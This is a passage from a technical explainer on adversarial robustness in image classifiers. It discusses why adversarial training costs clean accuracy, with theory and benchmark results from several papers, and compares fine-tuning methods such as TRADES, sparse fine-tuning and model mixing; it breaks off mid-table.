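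This test needs a large set of clean inputs. With 10,000 of them, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% produces about ten false alarms, and that count typically varies by about three through chance alone. Measuring the rate to within about 10% takes around 100,000 clean inputs.

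## Why does it cost accuracy, and must it?

In the phishing detector, a training step on an attack pushed a clean email towards a false alarm because the same weights affected both. More training on both emails removed the error, so this interference alone doesn't explain why networks are still less accurate on clean images after long training. Some researchers think the data make a trade-off between accuracy and robustness unavoidable, while others blame the networks, the amount of training data or the training methods.

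### One reliable feature and many weak ones

Tsipras and colleagues constructed an artificial task in which the loss is unavoidable, whatever the classifier and however much data it learns from. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first input, x₁, equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. Each of the other d inputs contains a weak signal and a lot of noise:

xᵢ = ηy + normally distributed noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1

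Suppose p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03. A single weak input has the same sign as the label only 51.2% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has a mean three standard deviations from zero, because averaging reduces the standard deviation of the noise to 0.01, so it has the right sign 99.87% of the time. The reliable input x₁ is right only 95% of the time, so a classifier trained for clean accuracy will depend mostly on the weak ones.

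An attacker who may change each input by ε = 0.06 can subtract 0.06y from every weak input. This turns the signal from 0.03y into −0.03y, so the average has the wrong sign 99.87% of the time. The same change can't flip the sign of x₁, which is 1 or −1.

### The limit on robust accuracy

After this attack, the weak inputs of an example with label +1 have the same distribution as those of a clean example with label −1. No classifier can use the weak inputs to distinguish the two, and this leads to a bound.

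Let a be the classifier's error rate on clean examples where x₁ is right, and b its error rate on clean examples where x₁ is wrong. Its clean error is then

p × a + (1 − p) × b

Now take an attacked example with label +1 where x₁ is right. It looks like a clean example with label −1 where x₁ is wrong. The classifier answers +1 only if it would have misclassified that clean example, which happens at rate b. By the same reasoning, it correctly classifies attacked examples where x₁ is wrong at rate a. Averaged over both labels, its accuracy under this attack is

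p × b + (1 − p) × a

If the clean error is at most δ, this is highest when all the errors fall on examples where x₁ is wrong. Then a = 0 and b = δ/(1 − p), so

robust accuracy ≤ δ × p/(1 − p)

With p = 0.95, the limits are:

| Clean accuracy | Highest possible robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| 95% | 95% |
| 96% | 76% |
| 98% | 38% |
| 99% | 19% |
| 99.9% | 1.9% |

A classifier that uses only x₁ achieves the results in the first row. Robustness therefore lowers clean accuracy by almost five points in this task. Tsipras and colleagues also prove that, for a linear classifier and a slightly stronger signal, ordinary training gives over 99% clean accuracy and under 1% robust accuracy, while adversarial training gives 95% for both.

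The bound applies only when ε is at least 2η. For smaller ε, the average of the weak inputs is still useful. Its robust accuracy is 97.7% at ε = 0.01, 84% at 0.02 and 50% at 0.03, so it helps a robust classifier less as ε grows.

Tsipras and colleagues tested this on real data by training linear classifiers to distinguish the MNIST digits 5 and 7. Ordinary training gave weight even to pixels that were barely correlated with the label, while adversarial training ignored pixels below a certain correlation. They also ran ordinary training on only the most strongly correlated pixels, and found that adding weaker ones raised clean accuracy but lowered robustness. These results fit the theory well, but classifying two digits with a linear model is very similar to the artificial task.

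### Fragile features in photographs

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, looked for the same kind of conflict in photographs. They define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number. For an input x with label y, either +1 or −1, a feature is useful if the average of y × f(x) is positive, and robustly useful if that average stays positive after the attacker makes the worst allowed change to every input. The weak inputs above are useful but not robustly useful, because the average falls from 0.03 to −0.03 under attack.

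Nobody can list the features of a photograph, so Ilyas and colleagues tested for fragile ones indirectly. They took each training image, chose a new class for it, and attacked the image until an ordinary network assigned it to that class. They then relabelled the image with the new class and trained another network from scratch on the results. To a person, almost every label in this training set is wrong. They tested the new network on unmodified images with their correct labels:

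| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet (nine broad classes) |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Attacked images, new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Attacked images, each class relabelled as the next | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the most striking because the visible content of its training images consistently points to the wrong class. A network that learned only from that content would do worse than guessing on the test set, so the attack patterns must contain information that also helps classify ordinary photographs. With random labels, the visible content may have leaked a small amount of information too.

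In another experiment, they tried to remove the fragile features. For each training image, they started from an unrelated image and changed it until an adversarially trained network's last hidden layer gave nearly the same output for both. They kept the original label and trained a new network on these rebuilt images without any attacks. As a control, they rebuilt the images using an ordinary network instead. In this test, attacks could change an image only by a limited Euclidean distance.

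| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean | ε = 0.25 | ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Ordinary training, images rebuilt from robust network | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary training, images rebuilt from ordinary network | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

Changing only the training images thus produced a good deal of robustness, although far less than adversarial training did.

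Both experiments are good evidence that ordinary networks use features that are predictive but fragile. They don't show that a network needs these features for high accuracy. The robust features of a photograph might be enough if the network learned them better. Ilyas and colleagues accept this possibility, and describe a task where some classifiers are perfectly accurate and robust but ordinary training finds a fragile one.

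### Distance between the classes

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argue that the standard image datasets don't force a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. They measured how far apart images of different classes are in datasets including SVHN, which contains images of house numbers. They defined the distance between two images as the largest difference in any one pixel, with pixel values running from 0 to 1.

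| Dataset | Smallest distance between training images of different classes | Usual ε | Distance divided by 2ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.005 | 18 |
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.1 | 3.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.031 | 3.4 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.031 | 1.5 |

The smallest distances between test images and training images of other classes are somewhat larger. Apart from a handful of duplicated or very noisy images, every distance is more than 2ε, so an attacker limited to ε cannot make two images from different classes identical, even by changing both.

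They combine these measurements with a theorem. Suppose every possible image of one class is at least 2r away from every possible image of any other class, and a classifier assigns each input to the class of the nearest possible image. An attack smaller than r leaves the input less than r from its own class and more than r from the others, so this classifier is right on every clean and every attacked input. The artificial task of Tsipras and colleagues doesn't meet the condition, because its noise has no upper limit and the two classes overlap.

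However, the theorem concerns all possible images, and the measurements cover only the collected ones. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this but still expect high accuracy and robustness to be achievable on the test sets. The gap seems more serious than that, because in high dimensions, distances within a sample are poor evidence about whether the classes overlap. Suppose somebody drew 50,000 examples from the artificial task with 10,000 weak inputs. Noise alone would almost certainly make any two examples with different labels differ by more than 4 in at least one input, which is over 30 times the distance of 0.12 that the theorem requires at ε = 0.06. The dataset would easily pass the separation test, yet a classifier with 99% clean accuracy on new examples still couldn't exceed 19% robust accuracy.

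Even if a robust and accurate classifier exists, training may not be able to find it. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) constructs a family of tasks, each of which has a classifier with 100% robust accuracy. One learning algorithm finds a linear classifier with 100% clean accuracy on every task, but no learning algorithm reaches 51% robust accuracy averaged over the tasks. The label can be predicted from the same fragile input feature in every task, whereas a robust classifier has to learn a different rule for each.

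People often cite human vision as proof that an image classifier can be both accurate and robust. Tsipras and colleagues reply that humans are less accurate than networks on some benchmarks, possibly because the networks use fragile features that humans ignore.

### Classifiers that are too simple

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, accepts that robust classifiers exist and suggests they may have to be more complex than the ones in use. He begins with a task much like the one above. Each of n inputs equals the label y with probability 0.51 and −y with probability 0.49.

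With 22,500 inputs, their sum averages 450 in the direction of the label, with a standard deviation of 150. A linear classifier that adds them up is right 99.87% of the time. An attacker who can change each input by 0.5 can shift the sum by 11,250, so this classifier has practically no robustness. Adding up more of the inputs improves clean accuracy but makes the classifier more vulnerable.

A slightly more complex classifier avoids the conflict completely by rounding every input to +1 or −1 before adding them up, which undoes any change smaller than 1. Rounding doesn't help in Tsipras and colleagues' task, because the noise spreads each weak input over a continuous range, leaving no original value to restore. A linear classifier behaves much the same on both tasks, but the data causes the loss of accuracy only in Tsipras and colleagues' task.

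Rounding takes little computation, so Nakkiran gives another example in which robustness needs a far more complex classifier. The label is a complicated function g of a string of random bits, and one additional input contains the label multiplied by ε. An ordinary classifier can read the label from that input. An attack of size ε can erase it, so a robust classifier has to compute g, which could take time exponential in the number of bits. For a real network to fail, g would only have to be too complicated for a network of its size.

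### Too little training data

In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) study a task in which accuracy and robustness don't conflict but robustness takes more examples to learn. The points in each of two classes are normally distributed around a mean, and one class's mean is the negative of the other's. A simple learner multiplies each training example by its label (+1 or −1), averages the results and uses the average as the weights of a linear classifier.

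For illustration, suppose there are 10,000 inputs, each with a mean of +1 or −1 depending on the class, and the noise has a standard deviation of 5:

| Training examples | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | over 99.9% | about 0% |
| 4 | almost 100% | about 29% |
| 9 | almost 100% | about 99% |

A linear classifier trained on one example has very noisy weights. On a clean input, the errors from this noise mostly cancel out. But an attack shifts the output by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, and the noise adds up in that sum. Training on more examples averages the noise away.

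Schmidt and colleagues prove that when one example is enough for clean accuracy, the number needed for robustness grows roughly as ε²√d, where d is the number of input dimensions. Doubling ε therefore roughly quadruples the data needed. No learning algorithm can improve on this by more than a logarithmic factor.

They also analyse a version with inputs of +1 and −1, where rounding again removes the problem and one example is enough. This may be why robustness is easier to achieve on MNIST, whose pixels are nearly all black or white. Adding a rounding step to the network greatly reduced the number of MNIST images needed for robust training. As they added training images on SVHN, clean accuracy levelled off well before robust accuracy.

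This mostly explains low robust accuracy. It doesn't explain why clean accuracy falls, because the true class means are the best weights for both clean and attacked inputs. But a constructed regression problem shows that, with few training examples, adding correctly labelled attacks to the training set can also make predictions on clean inputs worse.

The true rule is output = x₁ + x₃, and x₂ is irrelevant. The only clean training example is (1, 0, 0), with a target of 1. Gradient descent starting from zero weights reaches (1, 0, 0), which ignores x₃. If the three coordinates of clean inputs are independent with mean zero, and x₃ has a variance of 1, the mean squared error is 1.

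We now add an attacked copy, (0, 1, 1), whose correct target is also 1. Weight on either x₂ or x₃ would fit this example, so gradient descent divides the weight equally between them and finds (1, ½, ½). If x₂ has a large variance on clean inputs, say 9, the mean squared error rises to 9/4 + 1/4 = 2.5. The true rule fits both examples perfectly, and one more example that distinguishes x₂ from x₃ would reduce the error to zero.

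In a curve-fitting problem, *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019) reports that the gap in clean error between robust and ordinary training shrinks as the training set grows. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) proves that using additional unlabelled data can remove the conflict in linear regression. On CIFAR-10, this raised both clean and robust accuracy compared with adversarial training alone, at every size of labelled training set tested. At least part of the loss there must have come from a lack of data. (The comparison with adversarial training doesn't show how much of the gap to ordinary training remained.)

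### What happens as ε shrinks

*On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, October 2026) treats the problem geometrically. Its theorem compares two ideal classifiers for a task with two classes. The first, called the Bayes classifier, chooses the more likely class at every point, so it has the highest possible clean accuracy. The second has the lowest possible error under attacks of size ε. Both can divide the input space in any way, so neither is limited by a network's architecture.

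The theorem limits the distance between the regions that the two classifiers assign to a class. Within any bounded part of the input space, this distance is at most

- a constant × √ε if the Bayes classifier's boundary can have corners
- a constant × ε if the boundary is smooth

An earlier bound by two of the authors was proportional to ε^(1/(d+2)), which hardly shrinks with ε when d is large.

The proof assumes that the data have a continuous probability density that is positive everywhere, so there is no empty gap between the classes, unlike in Yang and colleagues' theorem. It also assumes that, near the boundary, the difference between the two classes' densities grows at least in proportion to the distance from it, so one class becomes clearly more likely as soon as an input moves away.

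The theorem measures accuracy by distance, but it also limits how much clean accuracy can be lost. At the Bayes boundary both classes are equally likely, so misclassifying a point very close to it barely reduces expected accuracy. Under the theorem's assumptions, the loss per point grows at most in proportion to the point's distance from the boundary, so moving the boundary by s causes a total loss at most proportional to s². For small ε, the total loss is at most proportional to ε² if the boundary is smooth and to ε if it has corners.

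This result is compatible with the bound of Tsipras and colleagues, who consider an attack at least twice as large as the weak signal. Morris and colleagues instead keep the task fixed and let the attack shrink. For any task that meets their assumptions, a small enough ε makes the loss of accuracy negligible, but the theorem doesn't establish whether 8/255 is small enough for photographs. That depends on the theorem's constant, which depends on the data and, for a smooth boundary, typically grows in proportion to the number of inputs.

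The version of the theorem for finite training sets requires on the order of ε^(−Cd) examples, where C is between 1.5 and 3. For CIFAR-10, with d = 3,072 inputs and ε = 8/255, even C = 1.5 gives a number with more than 6,900 digits. Real images probably fill only a tiny part of the input space and may need far fewer examples, but then the theorem's assumption about the density doesn't hold. The theorem also describes the best classifier for the training data and doesn't show that gradient descent will find it.

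### Which explanation fits the measurements?

The explanations lead to different expectations about the gap in clean accuracy between ordinary and adversarial training:

| Cause of the gap | More training data | Larger network | Larger ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict in the data | Some gap remains | Some gap remains | Gap grows as more features become unreliable |
| Classifier too simple | Some gap remains | Gap shrinks | Gap grows if the attack destroys more of the simple features |
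| Too little data | Gap shrinks | Little change | More data needed to close the gap |
| Poor training methods, classes far apart | Gap may shrink | Gap may shrink | No necessary gap until ε reaches half the distance between classes |

Measurements of network size partly support Nakkiran. Adversarial training reduced clean accuracy by 7.9 points in Mądry and colleagues' wide CIFAR-10 network and by 13.3 points in their narrow one. Yang and colleagues compared two MNIST networks using TRADES, a method that penalises changes in the output under attack. In the smaller network, clean accuracy fell from 99.20% with ordinary training to 97.54% with a strong penalty. The larger network lost no accuracy, scoring 99.51% with ordinary training and 99.59% with the penalty, but MNIST is an easy case.

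On CIFAR-10, the networks have enough capacity to fit the training set. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, an adversarially trained network correctly classified 99.8% of clean training images and 93.5% of attacked ones, but only 83.5% and 43.5% of the corresponding test images. The main problem is therefore a failure to generalize to new images. This fits the data-shortage explanation well, but it doesn't rule out a conflict in the data, because a large network could also memorize a training set from the artificial task.

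A better argument is that some changes to training improve both clean accuracy and accuracy under attack. When Yang and colleagues added dropout to adversarial training on SVHN, clean accuracy rose from 91.7% to 93.1% and accuracy under PGD rose from 54.2% to 57.9%. The network trained without dropout therefore can't have been at a limit set by the data.

Tsipras and colleagues found that as they enlarged the training set, the clean accuracy of adversarially trained networks fell behind that of ordinarily trained ones. This seems to contradict the idea that a shortage of data causes the accuracy loss. But if robust learning needs more examples, ordinary training should improve first and adversarial training later, so the gap would widen before it narrowed. The full CIFAR-10 training set of 50,000 images may be too small for the gap to start narrowing.

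Changing ε doesn't distinguish the explanations very well either. When Tsipras and colleagues limited the Euclidean length of the attack on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy fell by 0.4 points at ε = 20/255, 3.8 at 80/255 and 16.5 at 320/255. The drop grew about ninefold with the first fourfold increase in ε and about fourfold with the next. Morris and colleagues' theorem would suggest that the drop disappears quickly at small ε, but the weak features in the artificial task also do little harm when ε is small.

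When trained against per-pixel attacks at ε = 2/255, the same CIFAR-10 network lost 2.6 points of accuracy, although half the smallest measured distance between classes is about 27/255. That loss was avoidable if Yang and colleagues are right that the classes are separated, but some of it may have been unavoidable if the separation exists only in the sample.

More than one explanation for the loss of accuracy can hold for the same dataset. Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues (2024), in *A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training*, analyse linear classifiers whose features differ in usefulness and vulnerability. Defending some directions lowers clean accuracy, while others can be defended without lowering it. The accuracy loss on photographs could likewise be partly avoidable.

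The 2.3-point gap of the recent WideResNet-28-10 suggests that much of the older 7.9-point gap was avoidable, although its extra synthetic images make the comparison uneven. A fairer test would be to train both kinds of network on the same data and keep increasing the amount of data and the network size. A gap that levelled off above zero would be the best evidence so far that photographs contain the same conflict as Tsipras and colleagues' task.

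## How can fine-tuning keep more of the clean accuracy?

Adversarial fine-tuning is meant to add robustness to a network that is already accurate from ordinary training, without losing too much of that accuracy. Some methods raise robust accuracy only by lowering clean accuracy, or the reverse. Others improve this trade-off by raising one without lowering the other.

### Starting from a trained network

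Adversarial training needs far fewer updates when it starts from a trained network than when it starts from random weights. *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (2025) reports that a transformer with random initial weights reached barely 26% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images after 40 epochs of training on attacks. In *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, a transformer pretrained on ImageNet reached a clean test accuracy of 85.04% after 40 epochs of adversarial fine-tuning. The experiments used different settings, but the differences are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

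Only some of the existing features are worth keeping. Before fine-tuning, that second transformer had 96.26% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy, so it presumably relied on the fragile features that Ilyas and colleagues described. Almost every attack succeeds when fine-tuning begins, so the error signal p − t is large on nearly every training image. With a high learning rate, the first updates can overwrite useful features along with fragile ones.

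Jeddi, Shafiee and Wong (2020), in *A Simple Fine-tuning Is All You Need*, fine-tune for only ten epochs. They start with a low learning rate, raise it over the first few epochs and then cut it quickly. The slow start is meant to protect what the network has already learned, and the fast decay leaves less time for robust overfitting.

It is less clear how long ordinary training should last before the attacks begin. *Improving the affordability of robustness training for DNNs* (2020) reports that using clean images instead of attacked ones in the early epochs gave comparable final accuracy, but advises against using a fully converged ordinary network for this phase. Jeddi and colleagues start from fully trained networks, apparently without harm, perhaps because of their learning-rate schedule. Starting from clean-trained weights also helped in *Revisiting the Relationship between Adversarial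 and Clean Training* (2025), where removing them from the method lowered both clean and robust accuracy.

A network that is already robust to one kind of attack can be an even better starting point. *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single lₚ-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning* (2021) fine-tuned a ResNet-18 against several kinds of attack at once. Starting from an ordinary network caused a large drop in clean accuracy and gave less robustness than starting from a robust one, even after 15 epochs.

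### Fine-tuning compared with training from scratch

Jeddi and colleagues compared the two approaches on CIFAR-100 with the same architecture, a WideResNet-28-10. The test was 20-step PGD at ε = 8.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82% | 0% | about 750 |
| PGD from scratch | 62% | 20.5% | about 5,000 |
| Fine-tuning, training ε = 8 | 68.15% | 23.29% | 486 |
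| Fine-tuning, training ε = 10 | 66.57% | 25.12% | 486 |

Fine-tuning at ε = 8 lowered clean accuracy by about 14 points instead of 20, and the network was also more robust. The 486 minutes for fine-tuning can't include the ordinary training, which took longer than that. Both stages together take about 1,240 minutes, a quarter of the time for PGD training from scratch. If somebody has already trained the ordinary network, fine-tuning takes a tenth as long as PGD training from scratch.

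The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the starting weights, because the optimiser, the learning-rate schedule and the number of epochs probably differed too. Robust overfitting may have hurt the network trained from scratch. If so, keeping its best checkpoint would have narrowed the gap. Jeddi and colleagues also didn't test with AutoAttack.

On ImageNet, fine-tuning raised clean accuracy slightly but lowered robust accuracy by a similar amount. At ε = 2, a ResNet-50 trained from scratch with PGD had 68.0% clean and 45.0% robust accuracy, while a fine-tuned one had 69.5% and 43.0%. Fine-tuning took 32 hours, compared with about 280 for training from scratch.

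Better starting weights helped much more. Jeddi and colleagues also fine-tuned a ResNet-50 that had been pretrained with roughly a billion additional images, and it reached 74.5% clean and 50.5% robust accuracy. Training on attacks at that scale would have been impractical, but fine-tuning can benefit from a large dataset while attacking only the images in a smaller one. The gain was much smaller on CIFAR-10, where pretraining with 500,000 extra images added 0.3 points of clean accuracy and 1.1 points of robust accuracy.

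### Weighting the clean and attacked losses

The simplest way to set the balance is a weighted sum of the two losses:

(1 − α) × L(x, y) + α × L(x + δ, y)

Setting α = 1 trains the network only on attacked inputs, as Mądry and colleagues did, while α = ½ gives the equal mix of clean and attacked inputs that Goodfellow and colleagues used. Lowering α mostly trades robustness for clean accuracy, as happened when Tsipras and colleagues mixed clean images into each batch.

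Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, proposed a different second term. They split the robust error into two parts:

robust error = clean error + boundary error

The boundary error is the share of inputs that the network classifies correctly but that lie within ε of a point where its answer changes. Their method, TRADES, has one term for each part:

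L(x, y) + β × [the maximum over δ in S of D(f(x), f(x + δ))]

f(x) is the list of class probabilities that the network gives for x, and D measures how far apart two such lists are. A common choice for D is the KL divergence, the sum over classes of p × ln(p/q), where p and q are a class's probabilities in the two lists. It is zero when the lists are identical. The paper writes the weight β as 1/λ.

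Suppose an attack on a two-class network lowers the probability of the correct class from 82% to 18%. The clean loss is 0.20 and the attacked loss is 1.70, so the weighted sum with α = ½ is 0.95. The KL divergence is also 0.95, by coincidence, so the TRADES loss is 0.20 + 0.95 = 1.15 with β = 1, and it rises to 5.92 with β = 6.

The two methods differ more when the network is already wrong on the clean input. If it gives the same output for the clean and attacked versions, with 18% on the correct class, the weighted sum still pushes both outputs towards the correct label. The TRADES penalty is zero because the outputs match, so only the clean loss pushes the output towards the correct label. The penalty also doesn't use the label, so a trainer can apply it to unlabelled images.

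The attack has to maximise D instead of the usual loss. D is at its minimum at the clean input, where its gradient is zero, so Zhang and colleagues start the search from a tiny random change to that input.

### What happens as β increases

Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with ten values of β and tested it with 20-step PGD at ε = 0.031, about 8/255. Six of them show the pattern:

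| β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 0.4 | 87.91% | 41.50% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 2 | 85.22% | 48.22% |
| 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

Raising β from 0.1 to 1 gained about four points of robust accuracy for each point of clean accuracy lost. Raising it from 1 to 2 gained about two points for each point lost, and from 3 to 5 less than half a point. A very large β is therefore a poor choice here. At the extreme, a network can make the penalty zero by giving the same output for every image. On MNIST, raising β from 0.1 to 5 increased robust accuracy from 91.09% to 95.65% and lowered clean accuracy by only 0.25 points.

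Changing β moves a network along the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy, but Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that TRADES also offers better combinations of the two than other losses. With β = 1, a wide residual network trained with TRADES reached 88.64% clean accuracy and 49.14% accuracy under 20-step PGD. Their version of Kurakin and colleagues' mixed loss reached 85.25% and 45.89%.

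Later tests with AutoAttack, which did not exist when Zhang and colleagues ran theirs, are less favourable to TRADES. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with both standard methods. PGD training gave 82.92% clean and 46.74% robust accuracy, and TRADES gave 79.67% and 47.62%, so TRADES gained 0.9 points of robust accuracy but lost 3.3 points of clean accuracy. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* reports that TRADES was slightly better on both measures when all the weights of its transformer were fine-tuned, with 86.24% clean and 41.38% robust accuracy, compared with 85.04% and 41.16% for PGD training. TRADES is a convenient way to choose the balance between clean and robust accuracy, but whether it improves on PGD training seems to depend on the setup.

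### More data and larger networks

The largest improvements in both accuracies have come from scale. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained WideResNets with 6 to 316 million weights on 5 to 100 million synthetic CIFAR-10 images, using TRADES with β = 5. They then fitted a formula for the loss:

loss = A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ + E

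N is the number of weights and D is now the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as N and D grow, but E does not. Better synthetic images lower both B and E.

The formula helps a trainer divide a fixed amount of computation between network size and data. With good synthetic images, network size and data should grow at roughly the same rate. With poor images, more of the computation should go into a larger network. This approach matched the robustness of the best earlier method with 20% less training computation.

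Their best network used 300 million synthetic images and reached 74% accuracy under AutoAttack, three points above the previous record. It appears to be the WideResNet-94-16 at the top of the RobustBench ranking. Because of scale and better methods, its clean accuracy is 6.5 points higher than that of Mądry and colleagues' entry, and its robust accuracy is about 30 points higher.

Progress has been slower since. Wu and colleagues' vision transformer is about two points more accurate on clean images and one point more accurate under AutoAttack.

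Bartoldson and colleagues predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with unlimited synthetic images of perfect quality. They estimate that reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, roughly a billion times as many as their best network needed. Both figures extrapolate far beyond the networks they trained, and a better architecture or training method could change them.

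In a small study, people also classified only about 90% of the attacked images correctly. Bartoldson and colleagues conclude that about one attacked image in ten no longer fits its original label. If so, some changes within ε = 8 move an image into another class, although Yang and colleagues' distance measurements suggested the classes were too far apart for that.

### Updating only some of the weights

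If fine-tuning can overwrite useful features, freezing most of the weights might protect them. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* tests this idea. The method first runs one epoch of adversarial training and records the average size of each weight's gradient. It then fine-tunes only the 5% of weights with the largest gradients, chosen from the transformer's main matrices.

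The comparison below uses CIFAR-10 and also includes LoRA, a common method that freezes the original weights and trains small additional matrices. Each entry gives clean accuracy followed by accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Transformer | All weights | Selected weights | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 85.04% / 41.16% | 82.55% / 41.61% | 79.51% / 38.63% |
| ViT-S | 83.09% / 40.53% | 78.13% / 38.47% | 75.57% / 34.97% |
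| Swin-B | 72.00% / 35.92% | 67.37% / 33.20% | 67.29% / 29.85% |

Selecting weights improves on LoRA in every row, but it is not a good way to keep clean accuracy. Compared with updating all the weights, it improves either clean accuracy or robustness and worsens the other for ViT-B, and it worsens both for the other two models. Freezing a weight doesn't preserve what it contributes to the output, because its inputs change when earlier layers change. Updating more of the weights also gives the network more ways to correct its errors on clean images.

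Accuracy depends heavily on which weights are updated. In ViT-B, updating a random 5% of the weights gave only 52.32% clean accuracy and 11.92% accuracy under 20-step PGD. Choosing weights by their gradients on clean images raised these to only 54.33% and 25.36%.

The main practical benefit is lower memory use, which fell from 6.55 to 5.58 GiB. Training was no faster, because the method still computes every gradient. Even methods that skip most weight gradients save little time when the attack takes many steps. In *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?*, training only the last layer reduced training time by 39% with FGSM but only 11% with PGD.

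### Weaker attacks on images near the boundary

Wang and colleagues change the strength of the attack instead. In an experiment on CIFAR-10, they identified the training images that the network classified correctly but that an attack of only ε = 0.8 could make it misclassify. Weakening the attacks on these images during training hardly affected robust accuracy, and at a suitable attack strength it improved clean accuracy. Weakening the attacks on the other images greatly reduced robustness.

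The method therefore uses a smaller ε for images near the boundary. It also adds a second loss term. To compute it, the trainer makes two altered copies of an image (for example by cropping it), attacks both and blends the results. The term penalizes differences between the network's output on this blend and its outputs on the two unattacked copies, blended in the same proportions.

These are the results under AutoAttack, averaged over three runs:

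| Dataset and network | PGD training: clean / robust | New method: clean / robust |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 82.92% / 46.74% | 83.69% / 47.94% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 87.49% / 50.96% | 87.54% / 51.76% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 56.56% / 25.02% | 58.53% / 25.65% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28-10 | 59.95% / 27.27% | 59.89% / 27.81% |

The method improves the trade-off in three rows and leaves clean accuracy almost unchanged in the fourth. The gains are small, and an earlier method that also compares attacked copies of the same image achieves most of them. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, the earlier method reached 83.42% and 47.72%, and the remaining differences of 0.2 to 0.3 points are no larger than the variation between runs. Wang and colleagues present the newer method as full adversarial training, so its value in fine-tuning remains to be tested.

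### Mixing a robust network with an ordinary one

A trainer can also leave both networks as they are and combine their outputs. Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MixedNUTS*, compute the probability of each class as

(1 − α) × (ordinary network's probability) + α × (robust network's probability)

This works because robust networks tend to be much more confident when they are right than when they are wrong, even under attack. Ordinary networks can be extremely confident in wrong answers, so Bai and colleagues discard the ordinary network's confidence and assign a probability of 1 to the class it chooses.

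Suppose an attack fools the ordinary network but not the robust one. The combined prediction is correct only if the robust network gives the correct class a probability more than (1 − α)/α higher than the wrong class. With α = 0.6, the required margin is 0.67. If the robust network gives the correct class 85% and the wrong class 10%, its margin is 0.75, which is enough. On a clean image, the robust network might mistakenly give the wrong class 45% and the correct class 35%. That margin is only 0.10, so the ordinary network's answer is used. If α were below 0.5, the required margin would be more than 1, so the ordinary network's answer would be used whenever the two disagreed.

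Bai and colleagues improve the mixture by transforming the robust network's logits with a function with three adjustable parameters. The function widens the gap in confidence between correct and incorrect answers, and neither network needs more training.

On CIFAR-100, the mixture had 7.86 points higher clean accuracy than the best single robust network and 0.87 points lower robust accuracy. It still trades robust accuracy for clean accuracy, but it gains about nine points of clean accuracy for each point of robust accuracy it loses. By the break-even calculation used earlier for PGD training, the mixture makes fewer mistakes overall unless more than about 90% of the inputs are attacks. However, it has to run two networks on every input.

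Standard attacks alone were not a sufficient test, because reducing the ordinary network's output to a single choice removes its gradient and could cause gradient masking. Bai and colleagues used both AutoAttack and attacks designed to get around this problem, which makes the result more credible.

### When a robust teacher fails

In adversarial distillation, a student network learns from a robust teacher network. The student trains on attacked images, but its target is the teacher's list of probabilities instead of the correct label alone. Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, found that among publicly available robust networks, more robust teachers tended to produce less robust students.

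They trace the problem to training images that a particular student network can't learn to classify robustly. To identify these images, they trained 60 networks of each architecture, using six methods with ten random seeds each, and selected the images that all 60 misclassified at their best checkpoints. Of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, this selected 5,217 for ResNet-18 but only 1,559 for the much larger WideResNet-34-10, so the difficulty depends on the network as well as the image.

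A large teacher may classify these images confidently by using features that the student can't represent. In a two-class problem, suppose the student gives such an image a probability of 0.5. If the teacher's target is close to 1, the error signal is about −0.5, and it stays large because the student can't learn the features that would reduce it. Gradient descent then lowers the loss by memorising noise in the image, which gives attackers something new to exploit. If the teacher's target is also 0.5, the error signal is zero, so gradient descent doesn't push the student to memorise the noise.

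Lee and Chung prove that this happens in a simplified two-layer network that cannot use one of the features. They also tested the idea on CIFAR-10 by replacing up to 20% of the learnable training images with unlearnable ones. Robust overfitting worsened with PGD training and with a confident teacher, but hardly changed with an uncertain one.

In a larger comparison, they used five distillation methods with two teachers. Averaged over the methods, the students' final results were:

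| Teacher on the unlearnable images | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Fall in robust accuracy from its peak |
|---|---|---|---|
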